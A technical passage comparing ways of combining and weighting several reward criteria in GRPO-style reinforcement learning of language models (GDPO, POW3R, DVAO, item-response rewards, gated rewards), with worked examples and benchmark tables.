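Liu, Dong and colleagues added the batch step to keep the range of advantages steady as the number of rewards grows. Without it, K uncorrelated criteria of weight 1 produce a sum with a standard deviation of √K, which is 1.41 for two criteria and 4.47 for twenty. Training on twenty criteria would then take much larger steps than training on two at the same learning rate. In their tool-calling runs, training without the batch step occasionally failed to converge.

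In the batch step, subtracting the mean has no effect because the normalized scores in every group already add up to zero. The division scales every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it works like an automatic adjustment of the learning rate and doesn't change the balance between criteria or between prompts set in step 3.

GRPO gives the advantages in every group a standard deviation of 1, unless all the rewards tie. Under GDPO, a group has more effect on the model when more of its criteria vary. If every weight is 1 and the criteria are uncorrelated, a prompt with twenty varying criteria has advantages twice as large as those of a prompt with five. Dividing each prompt's weights by their total before training reverses this, so the prompt with five criteria has advantages twice as large. When each prompt has its own rubric, someone has to choose between these two weightings, because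 GDPO's normalization across the batch scales every prompt's advantages by the same factor.

A criterion still has no influence under either method if every rollout in the group gets the same score on it, whatever its weight, so "equal influence" applies only to criteria whose scores vary within a group. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, a 2026 paper that trains with GDPO, relies on the small constant in the denominator in such cases, such as when the format reward is 1 for every rollout.

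Influence isn't equal over a whole batch either. GDPO gives each reward a coefficient of 1 in every group where it varies, so a reward that varies in more groups has more influence. In the two-group example from the previous section, where only format varies in group 2, the coefficients under GDPO add up to 1 for correctness and 2 for format. Format therefore has 67% of the total, compared with 56% under GRPO and 33% under Dr. GRPO.

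### Does adding the rewards first hide differences?

Liu, Dong and colleagues illustrate their main argument with two yes/no rewards and groups of two rollouts. The totals in a group can be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. Summed-reward GRPO turns all three pairs into the same two advantages, −1 and +1. GDPO gives −1 and +1 when the rollouts differ on one reward, but −2 and +2 when one rollout earns both rewards and the other earns neither. They argue that the second case should send a stronger signal. (Their own figures are 0.71 and 1.41, because their code divides the squared deviations by G − 1 where the formula in the first section divides by G.)

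The arithmetic is right, but the example doesn't show that summing the rewards loses the difference between the two cases. The totals 0 and 2 are still further apart than 0 and 1. The difference disappears when GRPO divides by σ, which rescales every group to the same spread. Dr. GRPO also sums the rewards first but doesn't divide by σ, and it gives −0.5 and +0.5 in one case and −1 and +1 in the other, the same two-to-one ratio as GDPO.

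A summary for general readers by Liu, Dong and colleagues describes a different problem, in which an accurate but wordy response and a brief but wrong one get the same score. Summing the rewards does cause this kind of tie within a group, but whether GDPO breaks it depends on the other rollouts.

If the first two rollouts in a group of three pass only criterion 1 and the third passes only criterion 2, then r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1). The normalized scores are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which add to zero for every rollout, the same result as summed-reward GRPO. This happens whenever each rollout passes exactly one of two equally weighted criteria, because one set of normalized scores is then the negative of the other. An example is a group in which every response is either accurate but wordy or brief but wrong.

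The tie does break in a group of four where one rollout fails both criteria.

| Rollout | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Total | Summed-reward GRPO | Per-criterion normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |

Summing the criterion scores gives rollouts 1, 2 and 4 the same reward. Normalizing each criterion separately puts rollout 2 ahead of the other two because it was the only rollout to pass criterion 2, while two rollouts passed criterion 1.

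With equal weights, a rollout that passes only criterion 1 scores 1/s₁ − 1/s₂ more than one that passes only criterion 2, so the rollout that passes the criterion with the smaller spread scores higher. The spread is small when few rollouts pass or when few fail, so the method can favour either the rarer pass or the more common one. For example, if seven of eight rollouts pass criterion 1 and four pass criterion 2, a rollout that passes only criterion 1 gets −0.62 and one that passes only criterion 2 gets −1.65.

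The group's pass rates break these ties, not the quality of the responses, so the same two responses could swap places in another group. Giving both criteria a weight of 1 means that a pass on either is worth the same, and the tie reflects that. A designer who prefers accuracy to brevity can break the tie without changing the normalization by giving brevity a weight of 0.9.

*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, gives the most general form of the argument, with a proof for groups of at least three rollouts. If the trainer adds the rewards first, the advantage depends only on the total, so any mixture of scores with the same total leads to the same update. Normalizing each reward separately generally does not have this property. The proof is correct, but per-criterion normalization also produces one number per rollout. Within any one group, that number is a weighted sum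 of the raw scores, with w_k/s_k in place of w_k. Different mixtures can therefore still tie, though not the same ones as before. The method changes the relative weights of the criteria, so the tie argument depends on which relative weights the designer wants.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also count how many distinct advantage values each method can produce. GDPO produces more than GRPO, and the gap grows with the number of rollouts and rewards. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also raises the count slightly, but that variant did far worse on format than ordinary GRPO in the tool-calling results below, so a higher count does not by itself lead to better training.

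A stronger argument for normalizing separately concerns rewards that conflict. As *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains, opposing rewards can nearly cancel in the total, which leaves a very small σ. Dividing by it then turns trivial differences into large advantages. Suppose four rollouts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 on one reward and 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.92 on the other. The totals are 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02. Summed-reward GRPO gives the last rollout an advantage of +1.73 for a lead of 0.02. With per-criterion normalization, no advantage in the group exceeds 0.03 in size. GDPO's batch step does not undo this, because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. (Whether separate normalization amplifies noise inside a single criterion is another matter.)

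### Tool calling

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. For tool calling, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question, on the correctness and format rewards described earlier. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, which covers single calls, several calls at once and multi-turn conversations. The figures are averages over five runs of each method.

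| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without division by σ | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every measure. It led by 2.6 points in accuracy and 4.3 in format for the smaller model, and by 1.7 and 0.6 points for the larger one. The 0.6-point gain is too small to mean much without knowing how much results vary between runs. During training, GDPO reached higher values on both rewards, although the number of steps it needed to learn the format varied more from run to run.

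Without the division by σ, the correctness reward rose about as high as under GDPO and higher than under ordinary GRPO, but the format reward never improved. In the two-group example, GDPO gives format a larger share of the influence than either alternative, and in these runs the model also learned the format best under GDPO.

The comparison doesn't show whether GDPO did better because it normalizes within each group or only because it corrected a mismatch in scale. Correctness ranged over six points and format over one, so almost any correction would have helped format. A run that divided the correctness reward by six before summing would help distinguish these explanations. Ichihara and colleagues tried something close to this on translation, normalizing each reward with a mean and standard deviation fixed in advance, and it did almost as well as MO-GRPO.

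### Mathematics with a length limit

The mathematics task removes the scale mismatch because both rewards are yes/no. One is for a correct answer and the other is for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each model trained for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. They tested each model on five problem sets, with 16 attempts per problem and up to 32,000 tokens per attempt.

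GDPO kept to the length limit more often than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test set. It was more accurate than GRPO in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. With the smallest model, GDPO was more accurate on all five test sets, but with the 4-billion-parameter model it was more accurate on two and less accurate on two.

The hardest set, AIME 2024, consists of problems from an invitational competition for American high-school students.

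| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

No trained model matched its untrained version on AIME. Training made the models write much shorter answers, which lowered their accuracy on these problems. GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and also kept closer to the limit. Results were better on the easier sets, where the smallest model went from 62.0% to 69.0% on AMC problems with GDPO and to 64.5% with GRPO. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a lead of two or three points amounts to less than one problem, and Liu, Dong and colleagues report no run-to-run variation for this task.

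In the training curves for both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell. Neither equal weights nor equal influence stopped it from learning the easier reward first. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness. Under GRPO, correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. Rewarding length only when the answer was correct changed these priorities more than lowering the weight on length, which had little effect.

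The credit per pass may explain why GDPO's clearest gain was on length. In a group of 16 where half the answers are correct and one is too long, the standard deviation is 0.50 for correctness and 0.24 for length. Summed-reward GRPO penalizes being too long and being wrong equally. Under GDPO, the penalty before the batch step is 4.13 for being too long and 2.00 for being wrong. As the model learns the limit and violations become rarer, GDPO penalizes each one more heavily relative to a wrong answer. GDPO also gives extra credit to a single correct answer on a hard problem, which would fit the smaller losses on AIME. No run tests either effect in isolation.

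### Code, and the cost of another criterion

For the last task, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps. One reward was the share of test cases the program passed. The model received a second reward, for length, only if its response stayed within the limit and the program passed every test. In a second set of runs, they added a third reward for code that ran without errors. The table gives the share of test cases passed on four test sets.

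| Test set | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Taco | 45.1% | 48.4% | 44.4% | 45.1% |

With two rewards, models trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more of the tests than models trained with GRPO and broke the length limit about as often. With three rewards, both passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models broke the length limit 2.7 to 4.1 points less often, and their programs failed with errors 0.7 to 2.0 points less often.

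Liu, Dong and colleagues correctly read the three-reward result as a better balance. But when they added the third reward, GDPO's pass rate fell on all four test sets, by 3.3 points on Taco, while GRPO's rose on three of the four. Equal influence would produce this pattern. By Theorem 2, adding a third uncorrelated reward lowers each existing reward's correlation with the advantage from 0.71 to 0.58. These three rewards overlap, so the exact figures don't apply, but each new criterion still reduces the influence of the existing ones, including the most important one.

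The effect would be larger with a rubric. With 20 uncorrelated criteria of equal weight, each has a correlation of 0.22 with the advantage. Neither method's main experiments use close to 20 criteria. GDPO's use two or three rewards, and Ichihara and colleagues say they have not tested problems with three or more real-world objectives.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning runs, reports this kind of dilution. None of its four attempts to train with variants of GDPO beat a baseline with a single reward that gave credit for secondary qualities only when the answer was correct. The plain version, with five rewards, failed, and the diagnosis was dilution across the separate rewards. A later version, which budgeted the rewards, had learned nothing by about step 250, and the diagnosis was again that the main accuracy signal had become too weak. The other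 two runs crashed or ran out of memory, so they provide little evidence about normalization. These brief diagnoses from one project are weaker evidence than Liu, Dong and colleagues' controlled comparisons, but they come from a case with more rewards and one clear priority.

Ichihara and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They consider equal coefficients reasonable when the objectives are equally important and the main problem is mismatched scales, but they expect problems when the objectives differ in priority, such as safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable. For those cases they propose multiplying each normalized score by a weight, as step 3 of GDPO does, and they leave the choice of weights to future work.

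## The case for favouring criteria that separate the responses

Favouring criteria that separate the responses treats a criterion's spread as the learning signal, whereas equal influence treats it as an accident of scale that normalization should remove. When half of a group passes a criterion, training can move the model from the bad examples of the behavior toward the good ones, but there is nothing to compare when every rollout gets the same verdict. On this view, a criterion whose verdicts vary should count for more, at least until the model has learned it.

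Tyagi, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI made this case in May 2026 in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*. They argue that designers use the same weight to represent how much a criterion matters in a finished answer and to direct training, where it matters whether the current model can learn anything from the criterion. Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for the first purpose and adjusts them for the second.

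### How many criteria vary?

Tyagi and colleagues sampled groups of responses from two models before any rubric training, on 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and from their own set of questions about images. A judge marked every response on every criterion. Depending on the model and dataset, 17–26% of the criteria were passed by every response in the group and another 20–33% were failed by every response, so about half of the criteria had no variance. The human weights were essentially uncorrelated with variance, and roughly half of the most heavily weighted criteria had no variance.

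Two later papers found similar shares of unanimous criteria, meaning those that all or none of a group's rollouts met. *RuACT* tracked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model through medical training with groups of eight. No rollout met the criterion in 25% of cases and every rollout did in 36%, and the combined share stayed near 60% throughout training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* found that between 52% and 81% of criteria were unanimous, depending on the dataset and model.

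Tyagi and colleagues express the loss in terms of "training pressure", a criterion's share of the weight in its category. With fixed weights, 45–51% of this pressure fell on criteria whose scores did not vary.

### How POW3R adjusts the weights

POW3R needs a rubric whose criteria fall into categories, such as truthfulness or writing style. Each criterion j of each prompt has a human weight w_j and an adjustable factor α_j, which starts at 1. The reward is the average, over the K categories in the rubric, of the share of each category's adjusted weight that the response earns:

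R = (1/K) × Σ_k [ (sum of w_jα_jc_j in category k) / W_k ], where W_k = sum of w_jα_j in category k

After each epoch (one pass through the training prompts), POW3R updates the factors.

1. Compute the variance v_j of the judge's verdicts on the criterion within the group. For yes/no verdicts this is p_j(1 − p_j), where p_j is the pass rate.
2. Take g_j = √(v_j + 0.0001), which is almost exactly the spread.
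3. Divide g_j by the weighted average of g in the same category. The result, ρ_j, exceeds 1 if the criterion varies more than its neighbours.
4. Set a target halfway between 1 and ρ_j, but no lower than 0.67 and no higher than 1.5.
5. Move α_j one fifth of the way from its current value to the target.

A criterion keeps its old factor if the judge returned valid verdicts for fewer than three quarters of the rollouts. If no criterion in a category varies, the target is 1 for all of them. Training then runs ordinary GRPO on the new reward. For evaluation, Tyagi and colleagues use the unadjusted human weights on their image questions and the official scoring script on HealthBench.

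### What can the new factors change?

Subtracting the group mean already removes any criterion that does not vary within the group. Fixed weights therefore waste no training effort on such criteria, although the "pressure" figure suggests they do, so lowering the factors on these criteria seems pointless.

The reward formula shows what the lower factors do. After centring, criterion j in category k adds this to a rollout's advantage:

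w_jα_j(c_j − p_j) / (K W_k σ)

A unanimous criterion drops out of the numerator but stays in W_k, the category's total. Lowering its factor reduces W_k, which raises the credit for the other criteria in that category. POW3R therefore shifts weight between categories as well as among the varying criteria within each one.

Suppose a rubric has four accuracy criteria and two style criteria, all with weight 1. Half the responses in the group pass each style criterion and one of the accuracy criteria. On each of the other three accuracy criteria, the responses all pass or all fail. The table shows how much a pass adds to the reward.

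| | Pass on the varying accuracy criterion | Pass on one style criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Category average, all factors 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| POW3R after one update | 0.141 | 0.25 |
| POW3R with factors at their limits | 0.214 | 0.25 |

In a plain weighted sum, the two passes would be worth the same. Averaging by category halves the value of the accuracy pass, because its category also contains three criteria that don't separate the responses. POW3R's factors undo much of this reduction, so part of what POW3R corrects is a side effect of its own category averaging.

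With a single category, W_k scales the whole reward, so it cancels when GRPO divides by σ. The factors then affect only the relative weights of the criteria that vary, and the effect can be tiny. In the earlier group of eight, four rollouts passed A, one passed B and all passed C, with weights 1, 1 and 3. Because C has no spread, it lowers the category's average spread so much that A's target factor reaches the limit of 1.5 and B's comes to 1.46. Once the factors reach their targets, a pass on A earns only 3% more than a pass on B.

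The factors also lag behind the model. If every rollout followed a safety rule in earlier epochs, the rule's factor may be near 0.67 when a rollout breaks it. Against a varying criterion with a factor of 1.5, a stated weight ratio of 3 to 1 in the rule's favour would shrink to 1.34 to 1. The limits on the factors keep the ratio from shrinking further, and factors seldom differed that much in practice. In one 4-billion-parameter run that Tyagi and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of the factors within a category was between 0.06 and 0.09.

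Tyagi and colleagues also explain POW3R's benefit by a wider spread of total rewards, which grew by 25–37% when they replayed the sampled groups with the new weights. But GRPO divides by that spread, so widening it has no effect by itself except in groups whose rewards would otherwise tie exactly, where σ would be zero. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) address ties directly in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. Their "variance-aware" reward turns criterion verdicts into a continuous total so that fewer rollouts tie, but it does not weight criteria by spread.

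*RuACT* comes close to testing the tilt alone. One of its baselines, modelled on POW3R, multiplies each weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), calculated from the current group, and has no categories. Averaged over four medical and scientific benchmarks, it scored 57.28% against 56.52% for GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 45.27% against 45.04% with a smaller one. With the smaller model, it did worse than GRPO on both medical benchmarks. These are single runs of 200 steps, but the algebra predicts gains this small.

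A criterion that gives every rollout the same score becomes useful only if the rollouts or the judge's checks change, and *RuACT* changes both. After every rollout failed a criterion, adding it to the prompt raised the same untrained model's pass rate from 1.13% to 91.25%. The model could meet the criterion but rarely did so unprompted. During training, *RuACT* uses the model with the criterion in its prompt as a teacher for the model without it. When every rollout passes a criterion, *RuACT* splits it into finer ones that separate the rollouts and divides its weight among them. With both changes, the larger model reached 59.12%, and its gain over GRPO was more than three times that of the reweighting baseline. The extra judging and sampling make each step use more compute.

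### POW3R's results

Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 image questions and three on HealthBench prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and up to 664 steps. The table shows test scores in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and model | Untrained | Plain weighted sum | Category average | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
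| Images, Gemma3-4B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench, Gemma3-4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R came first in all six rows. On average it beat the plain sum by 2.2 points, of which 1.0 came from the category average alone and 1.2 from the changing factors. The consistent order is better evidence than any single gap, because the tables do not show how much the three runs differed.

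The headline count of 24 wins in 30 comparisons includes results other than these scores. Eighteen of the comparisons are on six outside benchmarks for image models, where POW3R won 14 times but never led the next-best method by more than 0.8 points. Another six compare the share of responses that met every required criterion. POW3R had the highest share for all three image models and for one of the three HealthBench models.

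Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached the same score in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps than whichever baseline was slower. They measured this with one model on the image questions, checking the score every 83 steps. POW3R reached 46% by step 83, the plain sum by step 249 and the category average by step 332. Against the faster baseline, the speed-up ranges from 2 to 3.5 across the four scores that all three methods reached. POW3R clearly learned faster in this setting, but the checks were too far apart for the exact ratios to mean much.

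### DVAO and the summed reward

Jiang and colleagues, at Alibaba, also published DVAO in May 2026. It takes the argument further and makes each criterion's weight proportional to its spread. After normalizing each criterion separately, it multiplies criterion k by w_ks_k/S, where S = w₁s₁ + … + w_Ks_K. This puts back the spread that the normalization took out, so the advantage is the total reward minus its mean, divided by S:

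A_i(DVAO) = (r_i − μ) / S

Summed-reward GRPO has the same numerator as DVAO but divides by σ, so DVAO's advantage is the ordinary advantage multiplied by σ/S, which is the same for every rollout in the group. The plain sum therefore already weights high-variance rewards the same way DVAO does, although Jiang and colleagues present DVAO as raising their weight.

The factor σ/S changes only how strongly each group counts. It equals 1 when all criteria rise and fall together. With equal implicit weights, it is 0.71 for two uncorrelated criteria, 0.22 for twenty uncorrelated criteria, and also 0.22 for two criteria with a correlation of −0.9. DVAO therefore takes smaller steps on prompts where the criteria disagree.

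This is useful when conflicting rewards nearly cancel. In the earlier group where GRPO turned a lead of 0.02 into an advantage of +1.73, DVAO gives +0.02, because S stays large when the rewards vary a lot in opposite directions. Per-criterion normalization also prevents this inflation, but it changes the relative worth of the criteria, which DVAO does not. Preventing the inflation is the strongest argument for normalizing each criterion separately, but it also supports using a different divisor.

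Jiang and colleagues also claim that DVAO regularizes the criteria against one another. Their argument relies on the derivative of the advantage with respect to one raw score, but GRPO treats advantages as fixed numbers when it computes an update, so this derivative never enters training. They report better results than summed-reward GRPO in mathematics and tool calling. The two methods differ only by the factor σ/S, so any such gain must come from the relative weight of different groups or the size of the steps. They also warn that DVAO may raise the weight of a badly designed reward that varies only because of noise, as the plain sum may.

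### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

A criterion's spread cannot show whether it separates good responses from bad ones. A vague criterion that a judge decides by coin toss has the largest possible spread. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, replaces the weighted sum with a statistical model from educational testing.

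Item response theory assumes that every test-taker has an unknown ability and that each question has two properties. Its difficulty is the ability at which half of the test-takers answer correctly, and its discrimination is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises around that point. Here the rollouts are the test-takers, the criteria are the questions, and ability is the quality z of a response:

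P(rollout passes criterion j) = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, b_j is the criterion's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates the network with the latest verdicts. A rollout's reward is the most probable z given all its verdicts and a bell-shaped prior, and GRPO normalizes it within the group as usual. The coin-toss criterion would have a discrimination near zero, so it would hardly affect the reward.

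If three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, a discrimination of 1 and a prior variance of 1, and three rollouts each fail a different one, a plain sum with equal weights ties the rollouts. The model's estimate is 0.37 for the rollout that fails the middle criterion, 0.34 for the one that fails the hardest and 0.25 for the one that fails the easiest, since failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of a poor response. Even a unanimous criterion affects the estimates somewhat. If all the rollouts fail it, the failure counts more against a response that otherwise looks good, which pulls the estimates closer together.

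The paper compares this reward with GRPO on the weighted sum, with POW3R and with DIVA, another method that weights criteria by their variance across responses. All four methods trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The table shows the share of available rubric points earned, averaged over four medical, scientific and general datasets.

| Reward | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 73.8% |
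| DIVA | 73.1% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| Item response theory | 75.5% |

POW3R also beat the plain sum here, by 0.9 points, which independently supports it. DIVA did worse than the plain sum, so weighting by variance does not reliably improve results. Each figure comes from one training run. The item-response reward gained most on criteria that the untrained model often failed, leading GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points on medium and harder criteria in the medical and science sets. With two other starting models, the share of criteria met barely differed from GRPO's (0.2 points lower with one and 0.1 higher with the other). The clearer practical benefit is reduced judging, because the item-response model predicts which criteria will be informative. Training can leave half of them unjudged and still match GRPO with full judging to within 0.1 points.

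The reward weights each criterion by how much it reveals about overall quality, not by the points the designer gave it. The model also assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality, so a better response is more likely to pass each of them. This is reasonable for a list of facts an answer should contain, but it fails for a rubric that rewards both brevity and completeness.

### What should a pass be worth?

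The methods in this camp all treat varying criteria as the most important, but they differ in which of these they favour. POW3R favours criteria with pass rates near one half. *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu, Da and colleagues, 2026) favours those with low pass rates. It trains agents on office tasks that span several services, such as a calendar and an email account, and a task succeeds only if the agent meets every criterion. After initial training, the agents met most of the easy criteria but seldom all of them. The method sets each criterion's weight to 0.01 plus that criterion's failure rate in the current group.

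The table shows the results of these rules for the group in which four of eight rollouts pass A, one passes B and all pass C. A and B have equal stated weights. Credit is how much passing a criterion raises a rollout's advantage, and push is how strongly the whole group moves the model toward passing it.

| Rule | Credit for B relative to A | Push toward B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DVAO | 1.00 | 0.44 |
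| POW3R, one category, settled factors | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Weights multiplied by 1 + 2p(1 − p) | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Per-criterion normalization | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| Weights set by failure rate | 1.74 | 0.76 |

The failure-rate rule gives more weight to the rarely passed criterion than per-criterion normalization does, and unlike normalization, it gives no extra weight to a criterion that nearly every rollout passes. If seven of eight rollouts pass, a pass earns about a quarter as much as a pass on A, and the penalty for a single failure is correspondingly small. On *CompoWorld*'s evaluation set, the run with this rule started behind the run without it, overtook it around step 50 and led by about 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale at step 140. This is one pair of runs, and the whole reinforcement-learning stage added only 1.2 points on average across eight benchmarks.

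*MetaRubric* also moves weight toward criteria that the model keeps failing. Errors on any one criterion are too sparse to adjust its weight reliably, so *MetaRubric* pools criteria of similar severity and role and adjusts the weights in each pool together.

Only the plain sum, in the first row of the table, keeps the weights the designer specified. If the designer decides that a correct dose is worth three times as much as a tidy layout, the plain sum makes it worth three times as much in every group, no matter how many other rollouts got the dose right. Any rule that adjusts weights by spread or pass rate makes this ratio depend on which other responses were sampled. Spread still determines where most of the update goes under the plain sum, but it doesn't change what a pass is worth. This is the best argument against both equal influence and reweighting, because criteria that vary should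 drive learning, and under the plain sum they already do.

The argument for keeping the exact ratios between weights is weaker when the weights are rough than when they are carefully chosen. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, gave every criterion with the same label the same weight, which is a rough measure of importance. The plain sum also doesn't help with a criterion that almost no rollout passes, though none of the reweighting rules can help in a group where every rollout fails it.

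The argument is strongest for rules that the model rarely breaks. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, drops criteria that nearly every rollout passes. One of its 21 fixed criteria requires the agent to use only allowed tools, and the untrained model broke this rule in 2.8% of 720 trial runs. At that rate, about one in five groups of eight rollouts would contain a violation. If the criterion is dropped, that violation does not lower the rollout's reward, whereas under the plain sum it would lower the reward by the criterion's full stated weight.

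## The case for settling priorities in the reward itself

Equal influence and reweighting by spread both set a criterion's influence from the scores in the group, which contain no information about how important the criterion is. Suppose seven of eight answers to a medical question recommend a safe dose and four of the eight are neatly laid out. On another question, seven are neat and four recommend a safe dose. The normalized scores are the same on both questions except that the two criteria are swapped, so a rule based only on these scores that favours the safe dose on the first question will favour neatness on the second.

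Only the designer knows that the dose matters more. On the third view, the designer should therefore set priorities before normalization, either by choosing the scale of each reward or by making one reward depend on another. GDPO allows the designer to weight the rewards, but its experiments suggest that weights alone are a weak way to set priorities.

### Lowering a weight

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this on the mathematics task with the 4,000-token limit, using the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The table shows averages over the five test sets. The untrained model scored 68.0% and exceeded the limit in 54.2% of its answers.

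| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% | 1.0% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.9% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed behavior under either method. Violations clearly rose only at 0.25, and even on AIME, the hardest set, they reached just 4.9% with GRPO and 3.9% with GDPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that when one objective is much easier than another, the model learns the easy one almost regardless of the weights.

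Part of the case for settling priorities in the reward itself is that GRPO's normalization can cancel a criterion's weight. In a group of 16 where every answer is wrong and four exceed the length limit, a length weight of 1 gives rewards of 1 and 0, and advantages of +0.58 for the short answers and −1.73 for the long ones. A weight of 0.25 gives rewards of 0.25 and 0 but exactly the same advantages, because the weight cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every answer in a group is wrong, as often happens on hard problems, the length weight therefore has no effect on the size of the push toward brevity.

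This can't be the whole explanation, because the weight does not cancel under GDPO and the results look much the same. However small a positive weight is, the model still earns reward for shortening an answer without losing correctness, and 500 training steps seem to be enough to learn this.

### Rewarding length only when the answer is right

Liu, Dong and colleagues then changed the reward itself. Following earlier work on shortening model answers, they used a gate, which grants one reward only if another reaches a set threshold. A response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct.

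| Response | Length weight 1 | Length weight 0.5 | Gated, length weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, within the limit | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Right, too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights and no gate, a short wrong answer ties with a long right one. Halving the weight on brevity breaks the tie but still rewards a wrong answer for being short. The gate rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, so a group in which every answer is wrong produces no update. Without the gate, the model would learn only to be brief from such a group. In the training curves with the gate, correctness dipped only slightly at the start and then recovered.

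| | Untrained | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AIME over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC accuracy | 82.9% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| AMC over the limit | 57.2% | 0.6% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 3.8% |

GDPO with the gate was the only one of the four setups to beat the untrained model on AIME. With the gate, both GRPO and GDPO exceeded the length limit more often, as expected when correctness comes first. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that GRPO relaxed the limit without gaining accuracy from the extra length.

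That holds at a length weight of 1, where GRPO averaged 68.3% accuracy with or without the gate, but not at the lower weights tested. With weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, gated GRPO averaged 70.0%, 70.4% and 70.6%, and gated GDPO averaged 70.4%, 70.8% and 71.2%. At these weights the gate added about two points under either method, while using GDPO instead of GRPO added about half a point. The results cover one model and include no measure of run-to-run variation, so half a point means little, but the gate improved accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons.

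GDPO stayed closer to the length limit at every weight, probably because it gives extra credit for a rare pass. Early in training, few correct answers to hard problems are short enough, so GDPO pushes harder toward brevity.

The gate also made the weights more useful. As the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, GRPO's violations on AIME rose steadily, from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2%. GDPO's rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then barely changed. GRPO would be easier to control here for a designer who wants to adjust the trade-off in small steps.

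### Fixing the scales in advance

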